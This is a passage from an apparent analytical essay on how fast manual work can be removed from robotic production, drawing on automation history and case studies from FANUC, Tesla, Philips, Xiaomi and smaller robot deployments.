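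Some of Brooks's evidence is already out of date. He quotes an estimate by the roboticist Benjie Holson that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to one to three centimeters. IIoT World reported that by April 2026 the G2, a robot made by the Chinese company AGIBOT, was placing tablets into test equipment with millimeter precision and succeeding more than 99.9 percent of the time. Brooks also cites a set of household challenges that Holson devised, and Binder points out that the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months. Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms. But a tablet is rigid and in plain view, so the G2's success is weak evidence that robots can handle screws inside a cabinet.

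### Whether the solutions arrive in time

A loop that doubles every year and has a manual share of 5 percent runs short of workers after 4.3 years. The Atlas robot gives some idea of how much engineers can do in that time. In a 2026 discussion of its design, Boston Dynamics engineers said they were building hardware for behavior they expect to be possible in 2028 and 2030. They were on the fifth version of the head and expected at least two more before shipping. Hyundai, which owns the company, plans to have Atlas sort parts at its Georgia plant from 2028 and assemble them from 2030, according to Money Today's *Detaching and reattaching the head... 'Only Atlas is possible'* (2026). The four years from the product's launch to its first assembly work would take up nearly all of the 4.3 years.

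Installing a proven robot for a simple job can be much quicker. AGIBOT needed only 36 hours to fit the G2 into its production line. Owners can also upgrade robots already at work. The owner of an Atlas, for example, can replace the head and its computer and keep the body. Most of the four years therefore goes into making the robot capable and reliable enough, and AI engineers could shorten the design work considerably.

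Testing is harder to speed up. To be 95 percent sure that a part fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, an engineer needs about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots working around the clock can complete those hours in less than two weeks. But two weeks of ordinary use can't show whether a seal will harden after three years. Engineers can age parts faster with heat or heavy loads, though these tests may miss some causes of failure.

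Binder argues that much of this work can happen before labor runs short. Building enough robots to replace today's workers would take several years, during which engineers could see where the first ones fail and improve them. People would meanwhile do the hardest jobs, with AI systems telling them what to do. This is a strong point because engineers can start before the loop is doubling every year. Slower growth would also give them more time. If the loop grew only as fast as the world's stock of robots has recently, they would have 26 years, enough for several generations of machines.

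New solutions reach new plants first. Suppose a loop doubles every year and starts with a manual share of 5 percent. Engineers later introduce a plant design that needs a tenth as many manual hours per unit of output. From then on, the loop builds only plants of this design, while the older plants keep running as before.

| New design arrives | Workers busy with manual steps by then | Output when workers run out (start = 1) | Years until workers run out |
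|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 191 | 7.6 |
| After 2 years | 20% | 164 | 7.4 |
| After 3 years | 40% | 128 | 7.0 |
| After 4 years | 80% | 56 | 5.8 |
| Never | – | 20 | 4.3 |

A two-year delay brings the shortage forward by less than three months, because most of the loop's plants are still to be built, but a four-year delay brings it forward by 21 months, because by then the old plants already employ most of the workers.

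A design that needs less manual work still helps if it arrives after all the workers are busy. Owners can close an old plant and use its workers to run ten new ones of the same size, so a late design interrupts rapid growth but doesn't end it. Ports, mines and power grids are harder to close because everything else depends on them. Binder expects some work on older equipment, especially work done by feel in confined places, to stay manual for a while, and thinks owners will scrap other equipment that robots can't repair.

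### Whether automation creates new manual work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied what happens to the people who remain in automated plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer can't think how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

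The operator also gets worse at these tasks through lack of practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only watching a machine, an experienced operator may have lost this skill, but still has to take over just when something unusual is going wrong. Watching is also difficult because people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in operator training.

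Later authors have found similar problems in other settings. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), generative AI has moved office workers from producing material to checking it. Liang expects AI to create new tasks in coordination and verification. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) notes that automated systems still depend on workers to supervise, maintain and repair them, and that designers often misunderstand what those workers do.

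How many hours of human labor the remaining manual steps require depends largely on whether a factory can wait for help. Suppose its robots need a person for ten hours a year. If they can stop safely and wait, one specialist who works 2,000 hours a year, and spends a quarter of them practicing, can look after 150 factories. If the factory needs a person within minutes, someone has to be there around the clock, which takes 8,760 hours a year, nearly 900 times as long as the work itself.

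Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which should cover most robot arms. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thinks the response must be automatic anyway, because a person would be too slow. That leaves people to handle processes that are costly to stop but slow enough for a person to help. A steelworks or a chemical plant may have many of these, so they could add more to the loop's manual hours than the robot factory does.

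None of this shows that automation increases the total amount of human work, and Bainbridge doesn't claim it does. She expects people to remain partly because automating some operations costs more than the product is worth, and partly because the public won't accept dangerous systems that run without people. Cost would matter less in a loop that was short of workers, because saving an hour of their time would justify far more spending. AGI could also take over the supervision without getting bored or forgetting its skills, although it might share blind spots with the systems it supervised.

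Growth can be rapid even if automation creates some new manual work. Suppose engineers need two years to automate all of a loop's current manual steps, but every hour they save creates a quarter of an hour of new work, such as looking after the new machines. If they then automate the new work in the same way, manual hours per unit fall by three-quarters every two years. This is equivalent to halving every year, which is just enough to sustain annual doubling of output. If every hour saved creates half an hour of new work, manual hours halve only every two years, and output eventually doubles no faster than every two years.

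*Data-Driven Automation* suggests that people have a temporary advantage at new tasks because machines have little data on them. How long it lasts depends on how much machines can learn from similar, older tasks. A loop that kept copying one design would create few new tasks, but it would also keep any manual steps the design needed. Frequent redesign would remove those steps sooner, but it would also create more unfamiliar faults for people to deal with.

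## How fast manual steps have been removed in practice

Once all its workers are busy, a loop that needs people and machines in fixed proportions can double every year only if its manual hours per unit halve every year. Automation in American business has been far slower. Jones and Tonetti's simulations start from an estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining manual tasks each year between 1950 and 2023.

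| Year | Tasks left to people | Share of them automated per year until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 67% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 45% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 28% | 1.7% |
| 2023 | 19% | – |

The pace also varied less between industries than one might expect. Over somewhat different periods, it was 1.6 percent a year in retail, 2.0 percent in farming, 2.4 percent in the car industry, 3.2 percent in software and 4.2 percent in computers and electronics.

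### How Jones and Tonetti measured automation

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated this using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each industry, they first asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked how automated each task was in one year of each decade, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

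They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but the March 2026 version has no margins of error. The prompt for the car industry also refers to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, evidently left over from the agriculture prompt. A language model that has to supply a percentage for every decade may also produce a smoother rise in automation than actually occurred.

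Even a perfect version of this measure would differ from the remaining manual share, because it counts tasks, not hours. The number of Americans at work more than doubled while machines took over most of the 1950 tasks, since people moved to the tasks that were left and produced far more. The list also leaves out work that automation created, such as servicing robots, unless that work counts as a new way of doing an old task. The measure therefore gives a rough idea of how steadily machines took over long-established work, but not of how many hours people now spend looking after the machines.

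Jones and Tonetti use the estimates to calculate how much growth depended on automating new tasks. Productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. In their accounting,

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

The baseline, which covers people's improvement and everything else, is about −0.1 percent. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Weighted by capital's average share of 35 percent, that faster improvement adds about 1.3 points.

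If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers and on σ. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had declined. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 3 percent. Growth plausibly depended on automating new tasks, but 87 percent is much too precise.

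In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a person. The 1.7 percent estimate therefore describes when automation began to pay at the wages of the time, though engineers may have known how to automate the tasks decades earlier.

### Barak's six-month halving

Boaz Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers a much faster pace. It starts from a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks they can complete doubles about every seven months. Barak rounds this to six. He then supposes that the share of an industry's tasks that would take a person longer than a time T is proportional to 1/T, so each doubling in the length of task that AI can handle halves the share it can't. An industry would then go from 50 to 97 percent automated in two years.

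Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it counts a task as automated as soon as AI could do it, even if no company has adopted the technology. He also says it contradicts Jones and Tonetti's history, and suggests that automating 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year may be more reasonable.

| Pace of automation | Remaining tasks halve every | Time to fall from 50% to 3% of tasks |
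|---|---|---|
| American business, 1950–2023 | 41 years | 163 years |
| Car industry, 1987–2017 | 29 years | 116 years |
| Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 17 years | 66 years |
| Barak's milder alternative | 7.3 years | 29 years |
| Needed for annual doubling by a loop short of workers (σ = 0.3) | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| Barak's aggressive assumption | 6 months | 2 years |

The pace that the loop needs lies between Barak's two assumptions, so it matters which is closer to the truth for physical work. The aggressive one fits physical work poorly, because how long a physical task takes is only weakly related to how hard it is for a robot. Machines already drive trucks around mines all day, but robots struggle to plug in a connector behind a flange, which takes a few seconds. Barak knows of no data on how quickly the range of tasks that robots can do is growing. His six-month halving might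 suit the paperwork and planning in heavy industry, but estimating the pace for mechanics' work requires evidence from factories.

### FANUC's robot-building plants

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, has used robots to make robots for decades. According to its *Integrated Report 2025*, FANUC achieved unmanned machining at night in 1980, and by 2002 it had robot cells that could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without anyone present. If the night runs in 1980 lasted 16 hours, the longest unmanned run grew 45-fold in 22 years, doubling about every four years. The hours of human work probably fell more slowly, because someone who comes once a month has more parts to load and more wear to check on each visit than someone who comes every morning.

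The 720 hours also seem to describe what the cells can do rather than how FANUC usually runs them. *Introduction of Factories*, FANUC's description of its current plants, mentions long hours of unmanned machining, "including nights and weekends". A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours.

The same description shows how much automation varies within one company:

| What the plant makes | What machines do | Where people still work |
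|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers for motors | All processes, from mounting circuit boards to testing | None mentioned |
| Robots | Moving finished robots to the test area and testing them | FANUC makes no claim that assembly is automatic |
| Small machining centers | Assembling tool changers | Assembling spindles, alongside robots |
| Injection molding machines | Final tests, with settings from a server | Assembling heavy parts, alongside robots |

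These descriptions come from FANUC and cover plants it likes to show to customers, so they are more likely to overstate automation than understate it. The workers in the last two rows are therefore good evidence that some work has been hard to automate, especially since FANUC gets its robots at cost, has more experience with them than almost any other company and pays Japanese wages. Low volumes may also partly explain why people still do this work, since FANUC needs far more motors than molding machines.

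In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring a huge FANUC factory where rows of machines ran untended. The group saw only one worker, who seemed to be carrying equipment for cleaning or lubrication, which suggests the kind of work that remains in the most automated factories.

FANUC's sheet-metal factory, which makes cabinets for robot controllers, has the most detailed record of how manual steps disappeared. It opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation, in an industry where operators usually work with the machines. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* lists the improvements since then:

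- The first building cut, bent, welded and painted the metal automatically, but it handled parts inefficiently and suffered many short stoppages.
- The second, in 2011, had a new layout with storage between machines, robots with built-in cameras, and arms designed to spare their cables.
- The third, in 2016, added automatic checks of bends and welds. It was about the same size as the second but had 25 percent more capacity.
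- FANUC began renewing the first building in 2022 and gave it 40 percent more capacity than the third. Wireless devices replaced some troublesome cables, and machines took over the cleaning of the dies.

After 22 years, FANUC's aim was to run for long hours "with minimal staff", which suggests that a few people are still needed. The renewed first building had 75 percent more capacity than the second building had 11 years earlier. If both had the same number of staff (FANUC gives no figures), manual hours per cabinet would have halved about every 14 years. That is faster than in the car industry as a whole, but roughly ten times too slow for a loop that has run out of workers.

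FANUC's total staff grew by 60 percent, from 6,327 to 10,113, between the financial years ending in March 2016 and March 2025, while its sales grew by 28 percent. The starting year matters because sales were strong in 2016. If the comparison starts a year later, sales per employee hardly change. Many of these employees design, sell or service machines, so the totals are a poor guide to hours worked on the factory floor. But a growing robot-run industry would need service too. FANUC has more than 280 service locations, and service accounts for 17 percent of its sales.

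FANUC could quickly build the robots it would need to double its plants. According to Anderson, more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories at its main site in 2014. A later article by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put FANUC's output at about 8,000 robots a month. At that rate, FANUC could build as many robots as the factories had in 2014 in ten days, or in a month if their number had since tripled. The plants could have made 11,000 a month, so orders limited production more than labor did, and FANUC had little reason to remove its last manual steps as fast as possible.

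### Tesla's retreat from automated assembly

Tesla had a strong reason to hurry because it had several hundred thousand reservations for the Model 3. It planned to build the car on an unusually automated line. At the end of March 2018, it made 2,020 cars in a week, short of its target of 2,500, according to Fortune (2018). Elon Musk, its chief executive, partly blamed automation and said the company had scrapped a complex network of conveyor belts.

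Tesla (2018) admitted in its first-quarter letter to investors that it had added "too much automation too quickly". People took over some or all of the work in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly, where workers and machines add components to the painted body. General assembly had fewer than 50 steps, so these two made up about 4 percent. Welding, painting and most other processes stayed highly automated.

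Another problem arose on the main assembly line, where hundreds of robotic lifters brought parts to the cars. The second-quarter letter from Tesla (2018) attributes it to the lifters' frequent downtime and the density of the line. Suppose a line has 300 lifters and stops whenever one of them does. If each lifter works 99.9 percent of the time, the line runs 74 percent of the time. If each works 99.5 percent of the time, the line runs only 22 percent of the time, even if every lifter is capable of its job. Storing parts between machines, as FANUC did in its second sheet-metal building, keeps one stoppage from halting everything else, but a densely packed line has little room to store them.

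Tesla's solution was to quickly build a second line, laid out like the one for its older cars. The company made about 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of June. Cars from the two lines cost about the same and were of similar quality.

General assembly accounted for only about 3 percent of the car's cost, excluding components. Even a perfect robot line could have saved Tesla no more than that 3 percent, while it was losing sales every week to delays. People were the cheapest solution because Tesla could hire them. A loop at its labor ceiling couldn't hire more people, so it would have to fix the lifters, spread out the line or redesign the car.

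Some of Tesla's automation was also unnecessary. Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) mentions a robot that placed fiberglass mats on battery packs. Tesla later decided that the car didn't need the mats.

In its first-quarter letter, Tesla called the return to manual work temporary and predicted that full automation would eventually take over again. Eight years later, people still do much of the final assembly in its plants. This could be because the work is too hard for robots, but it would be explained nearly as well if automating the work could save only 3 percent.

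### Wire harnesses and cheap labor

People still make wire harnesses by hand, laying out the wires on large boards, taping them into bundles and pushing the connectors together. It can be difficult to tell whether this work remains manual because robots handle loose wires badly or because carmakers can buy harnesses from countries with low wages, such as Mexico, Morocco and Tunisia.

In an invented example, a harness takes ten hours to make by hand, and a machine could make it for $200. At $4 an hour, the handwork costs $40, so nobody builds the machine. At $25 an hour, it costs $250, and the machine is cheaper. As long as low-wage workers are available, nobody finds out whether the machine would have worked. The obstacle is probably a mixture of low wages and technical difficulty, because wages in some harness plants have risen a good deal without bringing full automation.

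When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, harness plants in western Ukraine stopped work, and Volkswagen, BMW and Porsche had to halt some production in Germany within days. Suppliers responded mainly by making more harnesses by hand in other countries, which was sensible because the shortage lasted weeks and developing a new machine takes years. The episode shows that a missing manual step can quickly stop a largely automated factory, but not how long the industry would take to automate that step if it had no workers elsewhere.

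Philips allows a more direct comparison because it assembled electric shavers both with robots and by hand. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the company's plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, used 128 robot arms. It had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as the hand-assembly plant in Zhuhai, China. Hand assembly in Zhuhai was therefore not evidence that robots couldn't do the work. If the two plants had similar output, Drachten needed about 10 percent as much manual labor, so a workforce the size of Zhuhai's could support at most ten times Zhuhai's output with Drachten's methods.

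### Dark factories

A dark factory is a plant that can run with the lights off because nobody works on the production floor. One of the best-known recent examples is Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing, which opened in 2024 and can make about 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Press reports often give the rate as one every second, which would be more than 31 million a year.

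Xiaomi says machines carry out all the key processes, but the company decides which processes are key. A production floor that runs without lights can still have technicians in the next room, and the chips, screens and batteries come from suppliers that employ workers. Calculating the remaining manual share would require knowing how many hours people spend on maintenance, materials and faults for each phone, and comparing that with an ordinary phone factory.

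### How much attention current robots need

Companies rarely publish how often people have to intervene, how long their robots run between failures or how many technicians they employ per robot. These figures should be easy to collect, since factories around the world now have 5 million robots, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reported in August 2026 that humanoids are still slower than people at factory work.

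Unusually, Kim and colleagues timed the people as well as the robot on Neuromeka's motor line in South Korea. The operator had to repair one of the robot's cable connections every 2.6 hours on average. The operator also had to load parts four or five times an hour, so the line could not have run overnight without a larger supply of parts.

These timings are enough to estimate how much of the work remains manual. The table uses an assumed inspection time of 84 seconds per motor, with or without the robot.

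| What the calculation includes | Human seconds before | Human seconds with the robot | Remaining manual share | Labor ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldering only | 141 | 0.9 | 0.6% | About 160 times |
| Soldering and inspection of every motor | 225 | 85 | 38% | 2.6 times |
| Soldering and inspection of one motor in ten | 225 | 9.3 | 4% | 24 times |

The true share is somewhat higher in each case because the table leaves out loading and restarts. A company could accurately report that its robot had removed more than 99 percent of the soldering work even though more than a third of the human time at that stage remained.

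Installing the robots also takes skilled labor. Foundry Management & Technology's *How Fanuc Scaled Cobot Deployment* (2026) describes how Foliot, a Canadian furniture maker, adopted collaborative robots, which can work near people without a safety fence, to feed panels into its machines. After a pilot that began in 2023, Foliot installed 11 at its Quebec plant, and by 2026 it had 20 there and 13 in Las Vegas. Connecting them to older machines was difficult because some manufacturers hadn't supplied wiring diagrams. Simon Perreault, the vice president of operations, said that hiring an experienced programmer had greatly improved the speed and quality of the work, and that he should have done it first. Later installations mostly copied earlier ones.

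### Impossible or merely unprofitable

Foliot's robots paid for themselves in about 16 months, and Perreault advises other companies to look for projects that pay off in close to a year, though he says they are hard to find. A company with such a strict rule leaves much feasible automation undone. If a robot's only benefit is saved wages, a project that takes five years to pay off today would take one year if wages were five times as high. Wages in a loop that was short of workers could rise much more than fivefold.

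A manual step is evidence of a lasting limit on growth only if machines couldn't do it at any reasonable price. The cases differ in how much evidence they provide of such a limit.

| Manual step | Most likely reason that people did it | Evidence of a lasting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling shavers in Zhuhai | Low wages | None, since robots did it in Drachten |
| Feeding panels at Foliot before 2023 | Robots didn't pay back quickly enough | None |
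| Delivering parts on Tesla's second line | The robotic lifters broke down too often | Weak, since better lifters or a roomier line might have worked |
| Laying out wire harnesses | Both low wages and technical difficulty | Moderate |
| Assembling spindles and heavy parts at FANUC | Technical difficulty, perhaps with low volumes | Moderate |

None of these cases shows that a step is impossible to automate. The last two are the most informative because they have lasted through decades of progress in robotics, and the cost of robots is unlikely to explain the case of FANUC, which makes its own robots.

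Past rates of automation could also overstate future ones. Companies automate the easiest and most profitable tasks first, so the 19 percent of tasks that Jones and Tonetti count as still manual may be harder than those already automated. Higher wages would speed up automation and harder tasks would slow it down, but past rates don't show which effect would be larger.

### What records from before capable AI can show

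Almost all this evidence comes from robots that repeated programmed movements. An engineer had to plan each movement, place the parts exactly where the robot expected them and rewrite the program when the product changed. FANUC's chief executive calls the shortage of these engineers a serious issue. AI that could do their work would remove one of the main costs in the Foliot case and make automation worthwhile for many small batches. Historical rates therefore probably underestimate how fast steps that stayed manual because programming was expensive could be removed.

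They are a better guide to problems that don't depend on programming. Cables still wear out when they bend, dust still collects in machines, and a part still has to run for a long time before anyone knows how long it lasts. FANUC's improvements addressed both kinds of problem. AI could have helped with the layout of the second building and with the cameras, and might have found those solutions years earlier. The cable problem was discovered because robots ran until the cables failed.

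FANUC's pace also depended on how often it built, because its improvements came with new or renewed buildings, 5 to 11 years apart. A loop that doubles every year opens new plants continually, so it could apply what it learned much sooner. The last two generations of FANUC's sheet-metal factory raised capacity by 25 and 40 percent. Gains of that size would halve manual hours per unit about every two and a half years if a new generation came every year and each building had the same number of staff. That is more than five times FANUC's pace, but a loop at its labor ceiling would still double only every two and a half years.
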